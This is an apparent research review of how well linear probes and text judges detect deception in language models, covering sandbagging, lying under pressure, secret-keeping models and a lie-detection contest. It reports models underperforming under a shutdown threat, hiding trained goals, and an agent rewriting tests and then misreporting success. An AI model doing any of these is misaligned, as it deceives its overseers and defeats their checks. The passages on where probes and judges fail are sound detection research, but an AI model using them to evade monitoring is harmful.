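The same statements follow both prompts, so their content largely cancels out, whatever the probe learns from the instructions. A probe that had only learned to recognise an instruction to deceive would also be insensitive to the choice of facts. Detecting lies that the model wasn't explicitly told to tell would be better evidence that the probe responds to intent, but the default probe did badly on some of those.

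### Choosing among the probes

The researchers tested the probes on ten datasets of answers that Gemma 2 9B had generated itself. The default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose for its average performance, reached 0.721. When they picked the best deception-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean rose to 0.797. The gains were very uneven:

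| Test set | What the deceptive answers do | Default pair | Best pair for that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Convince a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | Spread disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | Stick to a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | Underperform on a capability test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK known facts | Lie under pressure about a known fact | 0.374 | 0.697 |

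The largest gain was on MASK known facts, where AUROC rose from 0.374 with the default probe to 0.697 with the best pair for this set. The default probe usually scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie. The best pair contrasted telling an inconvenient truth with giving a more convenient answer that may be inaccurate, which is close to what the model does in these scenarios. The probe fitted on this pair still scores a lie as less deceptive than an honest answer about three times in ten.

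One case suggests why the default probe did so badly. The model played a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe built from a pair about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the default probe partly detects departures from the assigned role, so it flags the truth when the spokesperson is supposed to lie.

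0.797 is a ceiling because a developer could not have made those choices without the test labels. Picking the highest of several scores can also raise the result by luck. The smallest dataset has 54 answers, half of them deceptive. If 16 independent probes scored answers at random on a set of that size, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on average. Real probes are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, and it shrinks with more data. On MASK known facts, which has about 200 answers, the same calculation gives about 0.57, so luck alone probably doesn't explain 0.697.

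To check whether the best probe had won by luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On MASK known facts, they chose the same probe in nine of ten random splits. But on the doubling-down set, the rankings in the two halves were only weakly correlated (0.20), so I would trust the 0.727 less.

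Even a stable choice needs labels, which brings back some of the dependence that instruction pairs were meant to avoid. To find the best single probe, the researchers used 150 labelled answers, with 25 honest and 25 deceptive ones from each of three datasets. They also used the sweep to tune the penalty on large weights. These examples were staged, so nobody had to catch them in deployment, but a developer who wants the best probe for failures in a particular product needs labelled examples that resemble those failures.

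A developer could instead choose the pair by its description. To test this, Natarajan and colleagues made a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception by telling the model to engage in it, using different wording from the training prompts. The matching probe ranked among the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets and beat the default on 12. They conclude that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance can reach the ceiling, which seems too strong to me. The synthetic lies followed explicit instructions, as the training examples did, and several of the datasets were easy for many of the probes. Still, the result supports writing a pair for the failure the developer is worried about, since it will usually beat the default.

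Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same limit with a different method. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They broke the training activations down into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Then they added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples of the new deception. Between 8 and 15 components were enough. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 when the model had to report on its own insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

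They also tried to choose the components without those labels. A language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to matter for deception elsewhere. A probe on the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, most of the way to the ceiling, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Rating components by their descriptions can therefore replace some of the labels, but a developer would still need labelled examples to check whether it had worked.

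### Model size and the number of directions

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, gave models multiple-choice questions reduced to two options and asked for a persuasive argument for one of them. They counted an argument for the wrong option as deceptive. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the final token, which is part of what Natarajan and colleagues discard. The texts in the two groups differ here, so the probe can use the content of the argument as well as any intention behind it.

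The probes worked better on larger models. Accuracy was about 50% (chance) for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% for ordinary models with 7 billion or more. It passed 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Within a model, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked about two-thirds of the way through.

Larger models may represent deception more clearly, but there are more mundane explanations for the trend. A small model may be unable to identify the correct option, in which case it would not be expected to represent its argument as false. Small models also followed the instructions less well. An evaluator classed 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, against 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that asking for an incorrect argument captures true deception.

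They also asked how many directions carry the information, using iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). The researcher fits a probe, removes its direction w from every activation, and fits another probe to what is left:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

The process repeats until new probes do no better than chance. Boxo and colleagues needed about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each round gives a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, so removing one probe's direction from a model's activations can leave plenty of information about deception behind.

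This doesn't show that there are 100 kinds of deception, though. In the worked example, removing the difference of means, (2, 1), moves both group averages to the same point, (0.2, −0.4). *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the averages are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the losses normally used to fit such classifiers, so one removal is enough. If we instead remove the logistic direction, (2, 0.25), the averages move to about (0.02, −0.12) and (−0.08, 0.62). Because they still differ, the next probe can still beat a constant guess.

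The same thing happens with real data. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues removed gender from word vectors with a single projection along the difference of means, where the iterative method took 10–15 rounds (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022). Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues prove for linear regression that the iterative method does not generally find the smallest set of directions (*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, 2022). The count of 20 to 100 therefore depends partly on the method and might have been much lower with another one.

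Testing each direction on several kinds of falsehood gives stronger evidence against a single deception direction. Ying and colleagues did this for truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B and found five, all at right angles to each other, that each separated true from false across every kind of statement and lie they tried. After removing these general directions, they found others that worked for one kind and were close to chance on the rest. A probe fitted to one kind of example can mix general and specific directions, and its accuracy on that kind doesn't show how much of each it uses.

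Six of the 16 deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues fitted from prompt pairs, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave very similar scores to the same answers, with an average correlation of 0.85. The probe for counterfeit evidence didn't match any of the others closely enough to be grouped with them. There seem to be several distinct directions for deception, though fewer than there are named types, and the prompt pair largely determines which direction a probe finds.

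## Building a test set when nobody can read a model's intent

Instruction pairs come with their labels, but testing a probe on more of them would mostly show that it recognises the instruction. To find out whether it detects deception that nobody asked for, the developer needs reliably labelled answers, some in which the model deceived someone unprompted and some in which it didn't. These labels are harder to get because they depend on what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

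Wrong labels can make a good probe look poor. Suppose that a share e of the answers labelled deceptive are really honest, and a share f of those labelled honest are really deceptive. If the mistakes are random, a probe that separates honesty from deception perfectly will still get only

AUROC = 1 − (e + f)/2

If a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong at random, a perfect probe will score only 0.75. Mistakes that follow a pattern can instead inflate a probe's score. If the labels count all role-play as deception, a probe that detects only role-play will score very well.

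### Reflex, role-play and changed belief

Much misleading behaviour comes from simple learned responses rather than strategy. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user has a particular name. Its answers mislead that user, but it has probably just learned a response to the name. They compare such cases to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is more likely.

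Researchers can run similar experiments on a model by changing what the prompt implies about the listener and checking whether the model's behaviour adapts. This is slow for a test set that needs hundreds of labels, but it is necessary because reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside the model, and a probe that detects one could miss the other.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a false reply is a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) often puts pressure on models by giving them a character to play. In one scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified material under the White House, and the President asks whether everything is secure after an incident that only the agent knows about. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and added stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering expression. MASK would label this reply dishonest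 because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But Gemini may have been writing dialogue for a character who lies, much as a novelist does, without lying to anyone itself.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most groups of these prompts much less plausible than a control set from real users. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have caused this suspicion, so the answers don't show that Gemini doubted the scenario while playing the agent. Still, several of the test sets that Natarajan and colleagues used to compare their probes came from MASK, so the same uncertainty applies to those scores.

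A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Telling it to stop role-playing did not restore its usual identity. That took extensive questioning with convincing evidence, or contrived prompts designed to break its instructions. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", a request to stop role-playing was enough. The researchers conclude that the first prompt had changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, and it would be wrong to label it a lie just because Gemini normally identifies itself correctly.

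This experiment was based on the Convincing Game, which Natarajan and colleagues also used to test their probes on Gemma 2 9B. The effect may differ between models, and nobody has shown that Gemma 2 9B believed its own claims in that game. But the model may not have been lying there, and the game produced one of the best results for probes built from instruction pairs.

### Labelling known falsehoods

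One way to avoid judging a model's intent is to label lies, whatever their purpose, instead of strategic deception. Lies are easier to produce, and a lie detector could still help expose a strategic deceiver. A developer could ask follow-up questions that force the model to either admit what it did or lie about it, then run the detector on the replies. Some deception would remain hard to label, such as the slanted judgement calls and weighing of evidence that EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* predicts will matter more as models take on research.

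Researchers usually get these labels through belief elicitation. They ask the model a question neutrally, record the answer as its belief, then ask again while putting the model under pressure and check whether the two answers contradict each other. The label no longer depends on the model's intent, but it still depends on its belief, so the Qwen example is still a problem. Role-play is also a problem, because it is unclear whether a false line spoken in character should count as a known falsehood.

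Elicitation can also miss lies, because it usually checks only one proposition. In another MASK scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks the model whether the staff know. The model says yes, then invents reassuring details, including that the pests stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge, so it labels the answer honest. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between MASK's labels and a language-model judge that read the whole transcript, and on inspection they often agreed with the judge. These errors are a serious problem when each answer has to serve as a test case for a probe, though they matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

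One lie-detection researcher accepts these difficulties and blames them for the field's slow progress, but remains optimistic, mainly because of this workaround. The researcher argues that for many factual statements it is possible to measure whether a model believes them, and that detecting statements a model disbelieves is valuable even when nobody can establish a motive.

Inferring a model's belief from its answers to neutral prompts is convincing for ordinary facts. If a model answers "Canberra" to a dozen neutral versions of a question and "Sydney" only when a user insists, its belief is fairly clear. The method is less convincing for a model's beliefs about its own goals, which matter most in the serious cases, because a model that hides a goal may also deny it in response to a supposedly neutral prompt.

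### Labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user and then does so, evaluators can label the response deceptive with little doubt. Smith and colleagues consider this a sound source of labels for current models, whose most sophisticated known deceptions have depended on written reasoning.

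If examples are labeled deceptive only when the model writes down its intent to deceive, any deception without such a statement goes into the honest group. A probe could then do well on the test by detecting language about deceiving, which a monitor could find by reading the text. The test would provide little evidence about how well the probe detects deception that leaves no trace in the text, where a probe would be most useful. Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

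### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also train a secret into a model and, because they know the secret, label the model's denials as lies. But training a model to say something does not establish what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying if it still believes the sky is blue, but not if it has come to believe the sky is green or has learned the words as a reflex.

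In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to hide something. For most of the families, they found limited evidence that the models believed something contrary to what they said. The developers of three families had checked only that the behaviour appeared. Asking a model about itself doesn't reliably show what it believes either. Llama 3.3 70B, which many of these projects start from, had not been trained to have hidden goals, but it falsely confessed to things such as hidden goals on 17–27% of yes-or-no questions, according to the researchers' summary of the paper.

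Cooney and colleagues then built 13 test models from two versions of Qwen, covering seven hidden behaviours. Each model discusses its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer. For example, one model treats the user as female. It answers that it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly, but it uses the feminine "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French.

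The translation is better evidence of belief than a confession, because the model has to use the belief to do another task. On new questions of this kind, the intended gender appeared in 60% of the older Qwen's answers and 78% of the newer one's. A model trained to underperform on maths questions in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. The researchers didn't expect 100%, since the models could answer some of the questions without using the secret. They also discarded any test answer whose chain of thought gave no clear sign of the belief.

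Checking a model's belief can also change it. Cooney and colleagues suggest that starting the model's reply with "The answer is" is probably harmless, but starting it with part of the answer might create the belief that the researcher wants to measure.

Smith and colleagues point out that this approach is circular, as do Cooney and colleagues. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers have to detect the lie by some other means. The test set can therefore contain only lies that at least one method already detects, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. The choice of method can also favour one kind of detector. Of the four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested on these models, a judge that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. They attribute this partly to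 having used the chain of thought to verify the models' beliefs.

Whether the test set needs labels for what the model believes depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the detector is one of several tools for finding bad behaviour, researchers can test whether it helps without proving what the model believes. But if the developer wants to claim that a model very probably has no hidden goal, the labels have to be about the model's beliefs.

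### Natural cases, generalisation and games

Models that work as agents give researchers more evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. If a coding agent rewrites the tests to make its program pass and then reports that the program passes every test, the record of its actions contradicts its report. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases. However, this workaround depends more than the others on catching failures, since someone has to notice the behaviour and then investigate its cause.

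The cause of dishonest behavior is often unclear. An agent may rewrite tests because training rewarded it, without aiming to mislead the person who reads its report. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that fits this explanation. Training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually had nearly the same effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted the models' own knowledge spread only weakly to unrelated kinds of dishonesty. So a natural example of dishonesty may be a real failure worth fixing without being strategic deception.

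A developer could instead fit a probe to simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. Such generalisation has often worked in machine learning, but testing it here requires labelled examples of strategic lies, which researchers lack.

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require labeling individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes pays off, and one of them gets a lie detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time. If the model with the detector wins clearly more often, the detector must be providing useful information.

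In Werewolf, some players secretly belong to the werewolf team, so a detector could learn to recognise werewolves rather than lies. Models may also struggle to lie well without private written reasoning, and lies are easy to detect when the detector has access to that reasoning. Even strong results would be evidence only about lying in games, so a developer would still have to assume that they carry over to deployment.

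### Why sycophancy is easier to check

Most of these difficulties are milder for sycophancy, because developers can test for it by comparing a model's answers with and without the user's opinion, whatever the model's motive. Smith and colleagues therefore expect ordinary post-training to be able to reduce sycophancy. The case for looking inside the model is stronger for strategic deception, which a model could hide from such comparisons. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. It supports probes for tasks such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but warns that internal deception is harder to evaluate because the correct label cannot be determined from the output text.

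Developers can therefore validate a sycophancy probe fairly well but have less need of one. A probe is still useful for scoring conversations in which nobody thought to run a comparison.

A model's rate of sycophancy is also easier to measure than whether any individual answer is sycophantic. Suppose that when users state an opinion, 12% of the model's answers switch towards it and 5% switch away from it. If random changes are equally common in both directions, about 7% of answers switched because of the user. A developer can track that figure from one version of the model to the next. But testing a probe requires a label on each answer, and nobody can tell which of the answers that switched towards the user's opinion were sycophantic and which changed at random.

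### Belief elicitation on a large scale

The most extensive recent attempt to label lies by elicitation ran into this problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They asked each model neutrally what it believed, asked again under pressure such as a threat or an assigned role, and treated contradictions as candidate lies. They also asked questions such as "Are you sure?" to see whether the model would stick to its claim.

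The settings covered different behaviours. Some came from MASK, including factual lies and role-play. In a chess setting, the system prompt threatened the model with permanent shutdown if it played too well, and the model picked a worse move than it had without the threat. Another setting used examples to teach the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Other settings tested for sycophancy and for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently when the message is presented as its own.

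Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers using simple signals, such as a drop in performance under pressure or more agreement after a user's hint. When they read the transcripts, many of the labels looked wrong. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 review the cases, given the correct answers and other details of the setup, and about 25% of the labels changed. The problem was mainly in sycophancy and self-sycophancy. Many apparent cases of sycophancy were probably random changes of answer, since a hint sometimes also moved answers away from the user's view. For self-sycophancy, label instability reached 46%. If GPT-5 was right and the original errors were spread evenly, a perfect detector tested on the original self-sycophancy labels would have had an AUROC of only 0.54.

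GPT-5's judgements may also be wrong. One person checked them, usually on ten examples per category, and agreed on all ten for sycophancy, eight for factual lies and six for games. The reviewed labels are better than the originals, but GPT-5 was instructed to decide from the content and the available evidence and not to infer intent, so the labels identify lies and contradictions rather than strategic deception.

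The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, or trained them further on a narrow task, to detect lies. Each detector read a transcript and answered a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter for yes or no. The researchers trained it on about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types, with equal numbers of lies and truths. They also tested it on the other lie types.

| Test | AUROC |
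|---|---|
| Lie types used in training, before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| Lie types used in training, after fine-tuning | 0.95 |
| Lie types left out of training, after fine-tuning | 0.70–0.75 |

The fine-tuned detectors barely beat the same models, prompted but not fine-tuned, on types of lie left out of training. Neither more training nor combining more types of lie closed the gap. Detectors did transfer between settings that looked alike. Training on cases where a model denied an ability in an ASCII text task helped to detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting.

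They offer further explanations that involve the labels. A model that followed the star may not have access to the reason for its choice. Its explanation would then be a sincere guess, and the question "Did you lie?" would have no answer that it could learn to report. Some of the sycophantic answers may have been automatic. A model playing a company spokesperson may also have taken on the spokesperson's beliefs, in which case the detector learned to recognize a change of context.

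These detectors were whole language models answering a question, not linear probes, so the 0.70–0.75 figure does not estimate how well a probe would do on new kinds of lie. A probe reads activations directly and might pick up information that the model fails to use when asked about itself. Hopkins and colleagues limit their negative result to fine-tuning on outputs and did not test methods that work on internal representations. Linear probes also have transfer problems. The truth probes, for example, barely worked on sycophantic lies.

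The problem with labels does apply to probes, because a probe tested on the same answers would be scored against the same labels. Developers also need to leave whole types of lie out of a probe's training and test on those. A developer who had tested only on familiar types would have seen a score of 0.95 and might have stopped testing.

The test set has another limitation for evaluating probes. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98–0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. If a model can recover the labels almost perfectly by reading the transcript, the test set can provide very little evidence that a probe detects anything the text doesn't reveal.

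We also can't tell from the gap between 0.95 on familiar types of lie and 0.70–0.75 on new ones whether lies share an internal sign. Random label errors are a poor explanation for the gap, because they would have lowered the score on familiar types too. But errors that differ from one type to another could produce it. If "lie" meant a contradiction of known facts in one setting, a character's line in another and an unexplained change of answer in a third, then even a detector that recognised real lies would do badly on some of them.

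## How probes perform on kinds of lie they were not trained on

Hopkins and colleagues' detectors, which were whole language models rather than linear probes, lost much of their accuracy on new types of lie. To run the same test on a linear probe, a developer fits it to one kind of deception, freezes its weights and threshold, and uses it to score answers from another kind. Adjusting the probe with labels from the second kind would use information that the developer won't have in deployment.

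A test of whether a probe works on a new kind of lie needs lies that differ from the training examples in more than subject. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that was trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and then separated lies from truths about other subjects, such as science, with an AUROC of 1.000. All the lies followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template.

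If a probe's AUROC on a new kind of lie is below 0.5, the probe tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on one of their sets of lies and tested it on plain true and false statements, where its AUROC was about 0.28.

A reversal can happen even when part of what the probe learned still holds. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 2), and a lie in its training data raises both entries of the activation by 1. Lies then score 1 + 2 = 3 points higher than honest answers. In the new data, a lie still raises the first entry by 1. But the second entry tracks writing style, and it falls by 1 because the new lies have a plainer style. Lies now score 1 point lower than honest answers (1 − 2 = −1). Multiplying every score by −1 would turn an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, but the developer needs labelled lies of the new kind to know to do this.

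A probe's threshold can also fail even when its scores still partly separate lies from honest replies. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. For a probe built from instruction pairs, median AUROC fell from 0.91 on lies that a prompt had asked for to 0.75 on the models trained to keep secrets. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing would give 0.50. They fitted a new probe to each model, so the drop didn't come from reusing a probe across models.

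Their own follow-up probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie?", held up somewhat better. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When they put the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt, without training the model, this probe still reached 0.85, while the instruction-pair probe was near chance. Training therefore seems to have hurt the follow-up probe, whereas the instruction-pair probe already failed on this kind of lie without it.

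### Role-play probes on deliberate underperformance

One researcher measured reversals in five Llama and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters, using three sets of labelled dialogues. The sets covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Mean AUROC was 0.88–0.91 on held-out examples from the set a probe was trained on, but 0.468 across 30 tests on a different set. The role-play probes reversed on sandbagging in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. These gaps are much too large to be explained by the sampling of test examples.

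Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the dialogues, so the small models were processing another model's lies. This makes the study a weaker test of whether a probe can detect a model's own deception.

Yoo and Skapars ran nearly the same test on one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, and got 0.606 on sandbagging, where the other study got 0.157. Both averaged activations over the whole response, but Yoo and Skapars read them about halfway through the model, while the other researcher read them a little over a quarter of the way through. A reversal between two kinds of lie can therefore depend on seemingly minor choices of method, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

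The choice of tokens also affects how well a probe performs. In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, the role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.221 on sandbagging when it averaged over the whole response, and 0.577 when the researcher fitted and tested it on the last four tokens. When the researcher replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen option, the whole-response figure rose to 0.428 and the four-token figure fell to 0.385. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens hardly affected performance, but they varied it within a single recipe and compared averages.

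The sandbagging set also seems to contain a shortcut, since probes trained and tested on it reached 0.99–1.00 even in the one-billion-parameter model. The questions came from two collections, and most of the deceptive answers belonged to one of them. Predicting deception from the collection alone gave an AUROC of 0.946. A probe could therefore score very well by recognising a question's subject, but it is not clear whether these probes did.

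Yoo and Skapars have the best evidence about why the role-play probe transfers poorly. They kept the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most. A probe fitted to labelled sandbagging answers within those components reached 0.869, so the components did contain information that could identify sandbagging. But when Yoo and Skapars kept only the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily, transfer was about as poor as before. The role-play probe was relying on features that separated its own training examples well but were of little use on other data.

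### Whether more varied training data helps

If a probe relies on incidental features, training it on more varied examples should make those features less useful. This works very well for writing style. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Kumar tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on text in a neutral style but did much worse when the style changed. After training on several styles, probes for two of the models averaged 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not seen.

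An unofficial summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports results for eight test styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm. Before training on varied styles, the probes' average AUROC across the eight was 0.759 for the four-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the gap between the two models nearly disappeared.

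However, the kind of lie never changed. A system prompt always told the model to answer factual questions falsely. According to the same summary, the model answered correctly anyway in 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, and this made no difference to the AUROC. The probes were probably detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model obeyed it. Training on varied styles usefully helps the probes detect that instruction in any style, but it doesn't prepare them to detect lies the model tells without being instructed to.

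Training on more varied kinds of lie has helped much less. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Combining more types of lie didn't help the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained. Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all their kinds of truth and lie, and it did well on each, but they didn't test it on new kinds.

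A developer can expect training on varied examples to protect a probe only against the kinds of variation those examples include. Matching a probe to an expected type of deception has the same limit, because someone has to anticipate that type.

How well a probe transfers can also depend on whether the model has gone through post-training. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred better between plain statements and sycophantic lies in base models, which had not gone through post-training, than in the chat versions. This suggests that post-training moved the direction for sycophancy away from the other directions for truth. A developer who tests transfer before post-training would have to test it again afterwards.

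### The Aletheia's Quest contest

A contest in July 2026 compared probes with detectors that only read text. Cadenza Labs, a lie-detection research group, ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers remote access to the internals of large models. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams built the datasets, and the final ranking would depend on entrants' average AUROC across test sets they had not seen.

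EleutherAI, an AI research group, entered a team that led for most of the month and later published an account. The suspect models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families and had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. Some had extra training that changed how they lied. For example, one version of Gemma called Somalia a delicious type of pasta. The organisers labelled lies by belief elicitation, so a statement that contradicted the model's belief counted as a lie whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone.

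The AUROCs below are for the two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families. The text judge and the three probes were the contest's baseline methods.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline text judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Three baseline probes | 0.561–0.746 | 0.523–0.569 | 0.565–0.644 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, with internal signals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

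The baseline judge beat the probes overall, but its whole lead came from Iris, which the EleutherAI team considers trivial. On Notus, the judge and the probes all scored close to chance. The probes' scores also varied widely between model families. One probe scored 0.989 on Qwen's Iris answers but 0.479 on Nemotron's.

Thresholds also failed here. Another baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.854 on Qwen's Iris answers but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, the score it would get by giving every answer the same label.

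EleutherAI's text-only method used Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model than the suspects, as the judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, removing hedging and persona. Finally, it used its own knowledge to label the reply "honest" or "deceptive". A single confident false claim was enough for "deceptive". The team ran this last step twice, swapping the order of the two labels, to cancel any preference for the first or second option.

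The gap between EleutherAI's entries and the baselines comes partly from tuning. The team built around 290 detector variants and could submit one every half hour, while the baselines stayed the same. Some of the improvement may be specific to Iris and Notus, and the final ranking depended on other data. But text-only detection had a lot of room to improve on Notus. On the last day, a team called SAIN reached roughly 0.95 with text alone and 0.97 with internal access.

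The rise from 0.926 to 0.945 is weak evidence about activation probes, because most of the internal signal came from a different method. The team showed the suspect model its own conversation as an outside auditor would see it, asked whether the last reply was honest, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They used a linear probe only when the conversation included tool use and the judge had found no factual claim to check.

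The team trained more than ten probe variants during the contest, and many did well on the development data but fell towards chance on the leaderboard. Afterwards, the team ran the five probes it still had on 28 datasets, which included secret keeping, sandbagging and concealment by agents. Each probe did very well on some datasets. The team also reports that every probe had at least one statistically significant reversal, which matters because an occasional reversal across 28 datasets could be luck.

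### How a judge can see through "I don't know"

EleutherAI's text-only score is surprising because a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and the judge had no access to the suspect's activations. The team suspected that the judge was using its own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can often answer the same questions.

They tested this with replies that contained no information. They asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They then paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know the answer. This was false for the 60 questions it always got right and true for the other 60.

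Three judge models from different families separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the reply couldn't have helped them. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly did better, at about 0.82. Among questions that Qwen knew equally well, the judges' performance was indistinguishable from chance. The judges were also at chance when the denials were about the model itself and had no outside factual answer.

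This stand-in works only where the judge and the suspect have learned roughly the same facts. A weaker judge will miss lies about facts that only the suspect has learned, and developers are likely to face this problem when they check a model more capable than any they trust. Extra training can also remove a fact from the suspect or add one that the judge lacks. Slanted judgement calls and omissions are even harder to catch because there is no single claim for the judge to check.

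The EleutherAI team expects stronger judges to do better, partly because they should be better at estimating what another model knows. So the most important factor is how much weaker the judge is than the suspect. But world knowledge would not help even a strong judge if the lie is about the suspect's own goals.

### Knowledge that is absent from the text

FAR.AI's Deception Team had this case in mind when it argued for internal methods in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny this unless someone supplied a password. An interrogator who reads only the denials has no evidence that they are false. Because the model can report its goal when given the password, the team thinks it is reasonable to say that the model knows about the goal.

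A probe also doesn't need the correct answer, which a weak text judge may not have, because it reads the monitored model's internal representations. A linear probe has no goals, so it could not collude with the model as a text judge might.

The argument is sound but limited, and the contest doesn't refute it. EleutherAI suspects that most of the contest's lies concerned world knowledge, where a text judge is strongest. But in FAR.AI's example, someone could notice the repeated word by comparing the model's answers on physics with its answers on other subjects. The example therefore shows that interrogation can fail, but not that the text contains no evidence.

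FAR.AI's team also acknowledges that generalisation may be harder for probes than for text judges. A text judge starts with broad knowledge of the world, whereas a new linear probe has only its training examples. If the probe picks out the wrong representation, it will fail on new data even though the model contains the right one. Yoo and Skapars found this failure in probes for sandbagging.

Cooney and colleagues' secret-keeping models, whose visible answers don't reveal that they are lying, are the closest to a direct test. The AUROC of 0.75 suggests that the activations contain some usable information, but a balanced accuracy of 0.52 or 0.65 is far too low for a developer to conclude that a model has no secret. Cooney and colleagues think detectors could still be one useful tool among several in an audit.

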